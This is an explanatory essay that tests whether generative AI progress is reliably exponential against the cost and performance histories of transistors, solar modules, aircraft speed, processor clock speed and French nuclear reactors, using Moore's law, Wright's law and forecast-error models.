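# Is the speed of AI progress reliably exponential? Technology cost and performance curves compared with generative AI

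## What does it mean for a technology to improve exponentially?

A technology improves exponentially when its cost falls or its performance rises by the same percentage in every period. For decades, for example, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, and computing became cheaper too. Solar panels and hard drives have also improved exponentially, but at different rates. Generative AI, which includes systems that produce text, code, images or actions, has improved quickly in recent years, and many people expect it to keep improving in the same way.

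### Straight lines, exponentials and S-curves

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. If x₀ is the starting value and b the yearly gain, then after t years

x = x₀ + b × t

Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period. With a yearly growth rate g (0.4 for 40%),

x = x₀ × (1 + g)^t

A quantity that grows exponentially doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where g is the annual growth rate and ln is the natural logarithm. This doubling time is 2.1 years at 40% a year, 7.3 years at 10%, and 23 years at 3%. A quantity that grows 1% a year is also growing exponentially, although it takes 70 years to double and in everyday speech "exponential" often just means "very fast". The formula also covers a steady fall, where g is negative and the result, without its minus sign, is the halving time. A cost that drops 10% a year halves in 6.6 years.

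An S-curve starts like an exponential, passes a midpoint and flattens towards a ceiling. The usual formula is the logistic function, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst proposed in 1838 for the growth of populations:

x = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

In a logistic curve, K is the ceiling, m is the year of the midpoint and k is the steepness. If x is the current level, the proportional growth rate is k × (1 − x/K), so it shrinks from the beginning and falls to half its initial value by the midpoint.

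All three series in the table start at 1. The linear series grows by 1 each year, the exponential series doubles each year, and the S-curve at first grows almost as fast as the exponential but has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Logarithm (base 10) of the exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.60 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.20 | 13.9 |
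| 6 | 7 | 64 | 1.81 | 39.3 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 2.41 | 72.1 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 3.01 | 91.2 |

The logarithms rise by the same step every two years, apart from rounding. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives log x = log x₀ + t × log(1 + g), which is a straight line with slope log(1 + g). A logarithmic scale spaces values by their logarithms, so equal distances stand for equal multiples, and the stretch from 1 to 10 is as long as the stretch from 10 to 100. Growth at a constant percentage therefore appears as a straight line, and a higher percentage makes the line steeper. The linear series flattens because its growth rate drops from 100% in the first year to 10% in the tenth.

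The S-curve in the table lies 3% below the exponential in year 2 and 13% below it in year 4. Ordinary measurement error can hide gaps of that size, so it is hard to tell from a few early data points which of the two curves a technology is on.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, made the best-known forecast of this kind. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) observed that the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component had doubled about every year. The number was then 50, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth within five years, or by 37% a year. In 1975 he slowed the forecast for the number of components to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*, and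 people now usually mean this pace when they refer to Moore's law.

Economists and engineers have since stretched the name to cover any steady percentage improvement with time. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write the general law as

cost = p₀ × e^(μt)

where p₀ is the cost at the start and μ is the rate of change, negative when the technology gets cheaper. Time is the only thing on the right-hand side that varies. The law makes no mention of research, investment or demand.

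Wright's law is older. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of building aircraft depended on how many the industry had already built. In its general form,

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Cumulative production is the number of units ever made, a is the cost of the first unit, and w measures how strongly experience lowers cost. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so the cost falls by the same percentage, called the learning rate, however long the doubling takes. Wright's law appears as a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic, while Moore's law appears as one when only the cost axis is logarithmic.

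Suppose that cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. Then 2^(−w) = 0.8, which gives w = 0.32. If cumulative production grows 40% a year, each year multiplies the cost by 1.4^(−0.32), or about 0.90, so the cost falls about 10% a year. The same data therefore fit Moore's law when cost is plotted against time and Wright's law when it is plotted against cumulative production.

Solar panels come close to these numbers. Max Roser's *Learning curves* (Our World in Data, 2023) reports that cumulative capacity rose from 0.3 megawatts in 1976 to 578,553 megawatts in 2019, while the price fell from $106.09 to $0.377 per watt. Capacity therefore doubled almost 21 times in 43 years, growing 40% a year, and the price fell 12% a year, or 24% per doubling. (A footnote to the article mistakenly gets 19% per doubling from the same figures. The price shrank by a factor of 1.31 at each doubling,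 and the footnote uses 0.31 as w, which should be 0.39. The 20% in the main text is an average over published studies.) *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates similar values from a 41-year series on solar modules: production grew 37% a year, the price fell 11% a year, and the learning rate was 23%.

The yearly change in log cost equals −w times the yearly change in log cumulative production. As long as production grows exponentially, the two laws therefore make the same forecast, and it is hard to tell them apart from past data. Their forecasts differ when production slows. If growth in cumulative production drops from 40% to 10% a year, the learning rate in the example can stay at 20% per doubling, but each doubling now takes 7.3 years, so Wright's law predicts that the cost will fall only 3% a year. Moore's law would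 still predict 10%. Which law is closer to the cause matters a good deal for a technology like AI, whose progress has come with fast-growing spending.

### The vocabulary of AI

A language model is a program that calculates, from the text so far, which piece of text is likely to come next. It writes answers, essays or computer code by repeating this calculation. Each piece, called a token, is about three quarters of an English word. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work through a task in many steps. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date.

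Training sets a model's parameters, which are its internal numbers. The developer's computers adjust them repeatedly until the model predicts a huge body of text well, then adjust them further through exercises that reward good answers. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer. The developer pays for training once per model, while inference costs money with every use. Compute is the amount of calculation that training or inference takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation adds or multiplies two numbers.

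Developers usually charge for inference by the token, so the cost of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens. If the price per token halves but a newer model uses ten times as many tokens to reason through the task, the task costs five times as much.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme that researchers use to compare models. Scores cannot pass 100%, so a chart of scores on any one benchmark must eventually flatten, even if the underlying ability keeps improving. Researchers have built two measures that don't have this limit.

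One measure of AI progress is the time horizon, from the research organisation METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines it as the time that humans typically take for the tasks a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may take minutes or days. A 50% success rate is low for most work, and the horizon at 80% is much shorter, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out.

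The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It gives each model a single score, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which estimates model ability and benchmark difficulty together, so that two models can share a scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of what AI services cost, builds its own combined score for similar reasons: no benchmark covers every model, and old benchmarks drop out of use as models master them.

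Whether a measure can grow exponentially depends on its scale. Minutes have a true zero, so one task can be twice as long as another. ECI points, like degrees Celsius, have no true zero, so a model with 150 points is not 20% more able than one with 125. A steady rise in ECI points is linear, and calling it exponential requires a further argument about how much ability a point represents. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

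### Three claims in "faster, better, cheaper"

No single number measures how good a technology is. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) makes this point about computers, which differ in speed, storage, size and cost. The paper uses the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit as its measure, which works well for a tonne of aluminium but less well for AI, because buyers keep moving to models that can do things no earlier model could.

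People who call AI "faster, better, cheaper" may mean that a fixed ability gets cheaper, that the best available ability improves, or that the best available ability gets cheaper. Some of these can be true while others are false, as the invented example in the table shows. The table gives the price of having an AI system do a task, sorted by how long the task would take a person.

| Task | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
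|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $10 | $5 | $2.50 | $1.25 |
| 2 hours | impossible | $20 | $10 | $5 |
| 4 hours | impossible | impossible | $40 | $20 |
| 8 hours | impossible | impossible | impossible | $80 |

Along each row, the price halves every year, so every fixed ability gets cheaper exponentially. The longest possible task doubles every year, so the best ability also improves exponentially, but its price rises from $10 to $80. In the same market, a customer with one-hour tasks pays half as much each year, while a customer who always buys the best ability pays twice as much. The trend also depends on the unit, since the best ability costs $10 per hour of human work in all four years.

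In 1965, Moore forecast that the design with the lowest cost per component would go from 50 components to about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as before. A circuit with twenty times as many components, each at a tenth of the cost, would cost about twice as much. His figures were round, so the doubling is only approximate, but the cost of a component could fall steeply even as the chip became more expensive.

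Like "cheaper", "faster" can describe either a fixed level of quality or the best models available. The wait for an answer of a given quality can shrink even as the best models take longer on each task because they attempt more.

### What "reliably" adds

A straight line on a logarithmic chart shows that a technology improved exponentially in the past. Progress is reliably exponential only if a forecaster could have predicted its rate in advance, within a stated margin of error. Farmer and Lafond imagine a sceptic asking how anyone knows that a historical trend will continue. They respond by attaching probabilities to the forecast, because a single predicted number can be dangerous when the uncertainty is large.

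Their model treats each year's change in log cost as a constant rate plus a random shock of typical size K. If a forecaster estimates the rate from m years of changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term reflects shocks that accumulate over time. The second reflects the estimated rate, which is always slightly off, an error that compounds with every year of the forecast. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues put K at 0.153. A ten-year forecast from five years of data then has a typical error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and using forty years of data reduces this to a factor of 1.7. The formula assumes that the underlying rate never changes, so a real break in the trend would add further error. Data series on generative AI are closer to five years long than forty, with the time-horizon data of Kwa and colleagues beginning in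 2019.

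## How regular are cost and performance curves across technologies?

Transistors and solar panels are famous because their costs fell so steadily, so they are a poor guide to what is typical. Researchers have therefore collected cost records for dozens of technologies and tested how well a forecaster could have predicted each one. They usually do this by hindcasting, which means choosing a past year, fitting a law to the data up to that year, forecasting the years after it and comparing the forecasts with the actual costs.

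Nagy and colleagues compared six laws using annual records for 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and memory chips. The records covered 10 to 39 years. Three of the laws were Moore's law, Wright's law and a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay. The fourth, Goddard's law, relates cost to the amount produced in a single year, so it attributes falling costs to economies of scale rather than experience. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's law uses both annual and cumulative production, and Nordhaus's law uses both time and cumulative production.

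Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Nordhaus's law fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it. This often happens with formulas that have many parameters and little data. Goddard's law did worse than the others over short horizons, which suggests that cumulative production contains some information that a single year's output lacks. But errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

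Moore's law was nearly as accurate as Wright's law because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the two laws then give the same forecast. Lafond and colleagues got a similar result with 51 technologies. Their Wright's law forecasts used the actual figures for later production, which no real forecaster would have, but were still only slightly more accurate than the Moore's law forecasts. When one law's forecast was badly wrong, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction.

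Errors of this kind grow quickly as forecasts look further ahead. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

### Where the forecast error comes from

The model behind the error formula in the previous section is a random walk with drift, which Farmer and Lafond write as

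y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

where y is the log of the cost, μ is the constant drift and n is the year's random shock, of typical size K. After τ years, the log cost is

y_(t+τ) = y_t + τμ + (n_(t+1) + … + n_(t+τ))

Shocks are permanent in this model. If a shortage of silicon makes solar panels 10% more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 10%. Under a trend line fitted through the data, the rise would be temporary and prices would be expected to return to the line.

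The forecaster doesn't know μ and has to estimate it as the average of the last m yearly changes. This average equals (y_t − y_(t−m))/m, so only the first and last data points affect it. The forecast is then y_t plus τ times the estimated drift, and the error has two parts:

error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + (sum of τ future shocks)

The shocks are independent, so the sum of τ future shocks has a variance of τK². The average of m past changes has a variance of K²/m, so τ times that average has a variance of τ²K²/m. Past and future shocks are also independent, so the total variance is K² × (τ + τ²/m). The table shows the factor τ + τ²/m for several horizons and lengths of record.

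| Years ahead (τ) | 3 yearly changes | 5 yearly changes | 10 yearly changes | 30 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 43.3 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 153.3 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 33.3 |

For a forecast three years ahead, the factor is 6 with three yearly changes (four years of data) and 3.3 with thirty. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is 35% larger with the shorter record. For a forecast ten years ahead, it is 80% larger. More data can shrink only the second term, so the factor for a three-year forecast can't fall below 3.

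These figures apply when the forecaster knows K. In practice the forecaster has to estimate K from the same short record, and Farmer and Lafond show that this multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3). The error rises by 7% with m = 30 yearly changes and doubles with five. With three, the formula has no finite value because the record is too short to give a usable estimate of the noise.

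To test the model, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, each using six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the model predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because a good or bad year tends to affect the next one. When they assumed that 63% of each year's shock carried over into the following year, the model matched the errors at nearly every horizon. But they chose 63% to get this match, and the average they measured directly was only about 25%, so the model may be missing something.

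Longer records gave better forecasts. As the number of yearly changes used rose from 4 to 16, the errors shrank about as much as the formula predicts for a technology whose underlying rate never changes. If rates had shifted often, adding older data might have made the forecasts worse. The result doesn't prove that rates are constant, but it would be hard to explain if they varied a lot. Over the longest horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although for horizons of up to 11 years the shortfall could be due to chance.

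### How much the rates differ

The 53 technologies improved at very different speeds. The table gives a selection from Farmer and Lafond's data, with the logarithmic rates converted to percentages.

| Technology | Years of data | Average fall in cost per year | Typical yearly shock (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 0.83 |
| Hard disks | 20 | 44% | 0.32 |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 0.24 |
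| Memory chips (DRAM) | 37 | 36% | 0.38 |
| Polyester fibre | 13 | 11% | 0.10 |
| Solar modules | 34 | 10% | 0.15 |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 20 | 4% | 0.05 |
| Beer (Japan) | 18 | 3% | 0.05 |
| Milk (US) | 79 | 2% | 0.02 |

Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. Across the whole set, the size of the shocks, K, is roughly 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly fall in log cost. A forecaster can therefore predict the price of milk to within a few per cent a year or two ahead, but the same method can easily miss the cost of DNA sequencing by a factor of two or more.

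Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, tried to estimate improvement rates for nearly all patented technologies. They sorted US patents into 1,757 domains, each containing inventions that perform the same function using the same scientific principles. Measured improvement rates existed for only 30 technologies, so they estimated the rest from patents. According to MIT News, their method relies on how central a domain's patents are in the patent citation network.

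The estimated improvement rates for the 1,757 domains run from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for software that manages client-server networks. More than 60% of the domains improve by less than 12.5% a year, according to a summary by the think tank ITIF (2020). Performance takes almost six years to double at 12.5% a year, so the pace of computing looks exceptional. The method can compare the domains' speeds, but it can't show that they all improve exponentially, because it extrapolates from 30 measured technologies and assigns each domain a constant percentage rate.

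### Are the datasets biased towards successes?

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13, including crude oil, maize, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, because their costs showed no statistically significant fall. Removing them makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but the test used each technology's whole record, including years that Farmer and Lafond then treated as unknown in their hindcasts. A forecaster working at the time could not have known which technologies would pass.

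Some products have shown no long-run improvement. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years without a trend. Farmer and Lafond also mention work on more than a hundred minerals, each of which changed in price by less than a factor of ten over a century.

Selection bias may be a bigger problem. Nagy and colleagues included every series they could find that met their conditions, and Farmer and Lafond also searched the literature. But people are more likely to publish a learning curve for a product that got cheaper, and an invention that never reached the market leaves no cost series. Lafond and colleagues warn of a "strong sample bias" and suspect that it also explains why early studies so often found a 20% fall in cost per doubling of production. In their own data, the estimated fall per doubling ranges from 5% for wind turbines to 86% for cars, although the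 figure for cars measures performance rather than cost.

The mix of products is also lopsided, since Farmer and Lafond class 39 of their 53 technologies as chemicals and include no software. Much of the chemical data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so those series end too early to show whether progress later stalled.

Predicting which technologies will succeed is harder than extending the curves of those that already have. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* gives a poor rating to the forecasts of breakthrough technologies in MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. The hindcasts therefore support the fairly narrow claim that a technology which has improved steadily for some years will probably keep improving at a similar rate, with errors that a forecaster can estimate.

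### Transistors

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Apple's M1 processor of 2020 had 16 billion, so the number doubled every 2.2 years on average for half a century. Some of the increase came from larger chips, since the M1 has about ten times the area, but most of it came from smaller transistors.

The cost of a transistor also fell, by a factor of about a hundred million over the 38 years of data in Farmer and Lafond's series. Transistor production grew about 80% a year over a similar period, and Lafond and colleagues' estimates imply that each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost by 44%, compared with 23% for solar modules. Smaller transistors also switched faster and used less power, although processor clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s.

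Part of this regularity was deliberate. Chip makers treated Moore's law as a target, and from the 1990s they published shared roadmaps to tell suppliers what the next generation of chips would need and when.

Meeting the target also took more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) compared the growth in transistor density with the industry's research spending, converted into an equivalent number of researchers. Keeping up the usual pace took about 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled about every ten years, while percentage growth in density per researcher fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level.

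The straight line therefore depended on exponential growth in research effort. If the industry had kept the number of researchers at its 1971 level, density would presumably have grown more slowly. The chart of past density doesn't show how long firms can afford to keep adding researchers.

### Solar modules

Price records for solar power go back to 1956, when a watt of capacity cost $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 a watt cost $0.82, about 2,330 times less, according to Farmer and Lafond. The price fell by an average of 13% a year over the whole period and by about 10% a year from 1980.

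The decline in prices was interrupted in the 2000s, when prices rose for a while, partly because materials became more expensive. Nagy and colleagues noted that industry experts expected the rise to be brief. By 2013, prices had fallen well below their earlier level.

Farmer and Lafond forecast that the price of solar modules would keep falling by about 10% a year after 2013, with a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Their central forecast works out at about 45 cents per watt for 2019. The actual price, according to Our World in Data, was 38 cents, and adjusting for inflation since 2013 would make it lower. Before that adjustment, the forecast was too high by a factor of about 1.2, which is less than the typical factor of 1.5 that the simple formula gives over six years. The forecast did well, although one result isn't enough to validate the method.

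Forecasts of how much solar capacity the world would install did much worse. Lafond and colleagues observed that academic and professional forecasters generally expected growth to slow, because the sun doesn't always shine and storing electricity is difficult. The main scenarios in successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* showed yearly installations levelling off, but installations kept rising. Even the agency's 2014 high-renewables scenario had solar panels supplying only 16% of the world's electricity by 2050.

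Farmer and Lafond contrasted this scenario with a simple extension of past growth, in which solar would supply 20% of all energy by 2027. That was far too optimistic. Solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the think tank Ember, and electricity is only part of energy use. Farmer and Lafond had cautioned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential. The experts expected growth to slow earlier than it did, and the extrapolation assumed it wouldn't slow, while the price stayed fairly close to its trend.

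### Does production make things cheaper?

Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation Wright's law describes, between cost and cumulative production, is well established but the causal link is not. Governments can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it if production drives costs down, but the same purchases might achieve little if the two are only correlated.

Falling costs could cause production to grow, rather than the reverse, since people buy more solar panels when the price falls. Production might also lower costs indirectly. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, who studied a large maker of specialty chemicals, argued that rising output leads a firm to expect higher sales, which makes research more worthwhile. Lafond and colleagues also cite work by Funk and Magee on technologies that improved significantly before much production experience had built up.

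Wright's original claim was narrower than what is now called Wright's law. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that he studied how the cost of a fixed aircraft design fell as workers gained experience and got better tools, and did not consider new designs. Experience and better tools also lower costs in modern chip factories, but most of the fall in transistor costs came from new designs and processes.

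Separating the effect of experience from that of a general trend over time requires a case in which production rose for reasons unrelated to price. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used the Second World War, when the US government ordered aircraft, ships and other equipment because the military needed them. The two contributed about equally to the fall in costs, according to Singh and colleagues' summary of the study.

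If the same split applied in peacetime, extra production would lower costs by about half as much as a simple reading of Wright's law suggests. Costs would still fall, though more slowly, if production stopped growing. But wartime factories may be a special case. They made huge numbers of similar items in a few years, which probably gave workers unusually good opportunities to learn.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

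The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies flatten out. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes his argument that each technology follows an S-curve, a new technology takes over as the old one levels off, and these successive S-curves add up to exponential growth. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. His main example is computing, where engineers moved from electromechanical relays to vacuum tubes, then to single transistors and then to integrated circuits.

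Successive S-curves can add up to steady exponential growth, but only if new technologies keep arriving at regular intervals and keep raising the performance ceiling by a similar factor. Suppose that each new technology has a ceiling ten times as high as the last and that one arrives every eight years. Performance then grows by an average of 33% a year, however sharply each curve flattens. If the next technology takes sixteen years to arrive, growth over that period averages only about 15% a year, and if none arrives, growth stops. Kurzweil's law assumes this regularity, but the S-curves themselves give no reason to expect it.

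Computing does fit the pattern over long periods. Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technologies have improved even faster than exponentially. Singh and colleagues distinguish components, which may follow S-curves, from whole technologies, which can improve exponentially for much longer. But computing is an example chosen in hindsight, after its successors had arrived, and nuclear power or drug discovery would have illustrated the pattern less well.

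Kurzweil extends the law beyond computing, tracing it from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang to a merger of human and artificial intelligence in the mid-2040s, which he calls humanity's destiny. Fisher and Severini report that several critics regard this as a religious argument rather than a scientific one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom shares some of Kurzweil's expectations but is more cautious. He thinks current trends will probably continue, but that nothing guarantees it.

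Fisher and Severini also describe an earlier forecast of this kind, by the American historian Henry Adams. In the 1900s, Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and derived a general law of accelerating progress from this. He concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Patents offer some evidence on how often breakthroughs occur. Edward Podolski of RMIT University (2025) reports an analysis that used language-processing software to sort more than 11 million US patents from 1969 to 2024 by novelty. The total number of inventions grew exponentially, but the numbers of radical and pioneering inventions have been flat since the early 2000s. A patent's wording is an imperfect guide to the invention's importance. A flat number of breakthroughs per year would also still be enough for steady exponential growth if each one multiplied performance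 by the same factor, but the acceleration that Kurzweil expects would require the breakthroughs to become larger.

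## Which technologies stopped improving, and what stopped them?

Airliners cruise no faster today than they did in 1960, and processor clocks have sped up only a little since 2004. Nuclear reactors in most Western countries became more expensive as builders gained experience, and for sixty years drug companies spent more and more on each new medicine. In each case, other measures of the technology kept improving.

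### Aircraft speed

Alberto Santos-Dumont set the first official airspeed record in 1906, at 41 km/h. On 28 July 1976 a Lockheed SR-71, a US Air Force reconnaissance jet, reached 3,530 km/h. The record had grown by an average of 6.6% a year for seventy years, doubling about every eleven years. No jet has officially beaten the SR-71's speed in the fifty years since. At the old rate the record would now be about 85,000 km/h, three times the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

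Jet and rocket engines produced most of the rise. Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, and the last propeller record before the Second World War was 755 km/h. Jet engines removed that limit and had more than doubled the record by 1956. The X-15, a rocket plane launched from under a bomber's wing, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, but its fuel lasted only a minute or two. Faster flight was possible, but nobody found a way to sell it to passengers.

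Airliners stopped getting faster earlier than military jets did.

| Entered service | Airliner | Engines | Approximate cruising speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | Douglas DC-3 | Propeller | 300 km/h |
| 1953 | Douglas DC-7 | Propeller | 560 km/h |
| 1958 | Boeing 707 | Jet | 900 km/h |
| 1970 | Boeing 747 | Jet | 900 km/h |
| 1976 | Concorde | Jet | 2,150 km/h |
| 2011 | Boeing 787 | Jet | 900 km/h |

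The speed of sound is about 1,060 km/h at cruising altitude. Just below it, shock waves form on the wings and drag rises steeply. Drag stays high at supersonic speeds. Concorde produced about 7 tonnes of lift for each tonne of drag, compared with about 17 for a Boeing 747, so it needed roughly 2.4 times as much thrust per tonne of aircraft. It burned about as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a 747 carrying four times as many passengers. Heat was also a problem at twice the speed of sound, where Concorde's nose reached about 120°C, close to the limit for its aluminium alloy. The faster SR-71 needed a titanium airframe.

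Each gain in speed also saves less time than the one before. On a 5,500 km flight, going from 300 to 900 km/h saves about 12 hours. Tripling the speed again saves only about 4 more hours, and a faster plane doesn't shorten the trip to and from the airport.

Airlines took options on more than 70 Concordes, but only British Airways and Air France flew them, with 14 aircraft between them. British Airways later made an operating profit on Concorde, but by then the British and French governments had written off the development costs. Both airlines retired the aircraft in 2003, three years after a fatal crash near Paris.

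In April 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, because their shock waves reach the ground as a loud boom. The ban ruled out supersonic flights on routes such as New York to Los Angeles. Pan Am and TWA had already dropped their Concorde options that January. They may have expected the ban, which the FAA had proposed in 1970, but Concorde's running costs were a good reason to withdraw even without it.

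In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban and set noise limits instead. The US company Boom Supersonic had flown a small test aircraft past the speed of sound that January. It plans an airliner that would cruise at 1.7 times the speed of sound, slower than Concorde flew in 1976.

While cruising speed stayed flat, flying became cheaper and safer. Zheng and Rutherford (2020), of the International Council on Clean Transportation, estimated that the average fuel burn of new airliners fell 41% between 1970 and 2019, or about 1% a year. Adjusted for inflation, US fares per mile roughly halved in the four decades after the government deregulated airlines in 1978, partly because airlines filled more of their seats.

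Safety improved much faster. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) estimated that about one in 350,000 passengers who boarded a flight in 1968–1977 died in an accident or attack, compared with one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk therefore halved about every nine years. Judging aviation only by its top speed, which stopped rising in 1976, would miss this half-century of exponential progress.

### Processor clock speed

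A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it performs per second. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 0.74 megahertz in 1971, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, about 5,100 times as fast, which is growth of 30% a year. Intel then cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz version. Twenty years later, its fastest desktop chip reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, so growth had slowed to 2.5% a year. At the earlier rate, the chip would have passed 500 gigahertz.

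The earlier growth depended on a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974. A transistor uses power each time it switches, and this power is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Dennard scaling means shrinking transistors and cutting their voltage by the same factor. Suppose that a new generation of transistors is 0.7 times as wide and as long as the last, and runs at 0.7 times the voltage. Each one takes up half the area and has 0.7 times the capacitance, a measure of how much charge it has to move at a given voltage. It can also switch 1.4 times as fast. Power per transistor then changes by a factor of 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about 0.5. Twice as many transistors fit on the chip and each uses half as much power, so the chip gets no hotter.

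The rule stops working if the voltage can't fall. The table shows what happens over one generation in three cases.

| Change per generation | Dennard scaling | Voltage fixed, clock faster | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Voltage | × 0.7 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
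| Power per unit of area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

Leakage kept the supply voltage from falling. A transistor turns on above a certain threshold voltage, but some current leaks through even when it is off. Lowering the supply voltage without losing speed requires a lower threshold, and at room temperature each cut of 60 millivolts can multiply the leakage by up to ten. This ratio depends on temperature, not transistor size, so making transistors smaller doesn't help. By the early 2000s, current also leaked through the transistor's insulating layer, which was only about five atoms thick.

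Supply voltages dropped from 5 volts in the early 1990s to little more than 1 volt by 2004. By that year, desktop processors were using about 100 watts, near the limit of what an ordinary fan could cool. Voltages have fallen only slightly since, and with voltage nearly constant, raising the clock speed at the old pace would have doubled the heat per unit of area with every generation.

Transistor density kept rising, so manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Intel and AMD both sold dual-core desktop chips from 2005. Cores only help with work that programmers can split up. If a fraction p of a program can run in parallel on n cores, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up as

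1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90% of a program's running time can be split across cores, sixteen cores make the program 6.4 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast.

Hennessy and Patterson estimate in their textbook *Computer Architecture* that the performance of a single processor grew 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% a year until 2011, 12% until 2015 and about 3.5% after that. Performance growth slowed more gradually than clock speed growth because engineers found ways to get more work out of each clock cycle.

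Specialised chips did better on work that splits into many similar calculations, such as graphics and AI. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that AI developers bought in large numbers, has a clock speed below 2 gigahertz, about half that of the 2004 Pentium 4. But it has almost 17,000 small arithmetic units that run in parallel. Clock speed never returned to its old growth rate, but for this kind of work it no longer mattered much.

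### Nuclear construction costs

France built 58 pressurised water reactors between 1971 and 1999, and they came to supply nearly 80% of its electricity. France was the country most likely to get cheaper reactors from experience, because a single state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered them in large batches of the same design, and safety rules were stable.

French nuclear reactors became more expensive to build as the country built more of them. The energy researcher Arnulf Grubler called this "negative learning by doing" in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010). An earlier version, *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009), gives the detailed figures. Adjusted for inflation, a kilowatt of capacity cost about 4,200 francs in 1974, 7,000 in 1984 and 10,000 in 1990. The last four reactors cost about 14,500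 francs per kilowatt, roughly 3.5 times as much as the first ones. Construction also took longer with almost every new series.

| Series | Capacity per reactor | Number built | Average construction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 900 MW | 6 | 63 months |
| CP1 | 900 MW | 18 | 65 months |
| CP2 | 900 MW | 10 | 67 months |
| P4 | 1,300 MW | 8 | 78 months |
| P'4 | 1,300 MW | 12 | 90 months |
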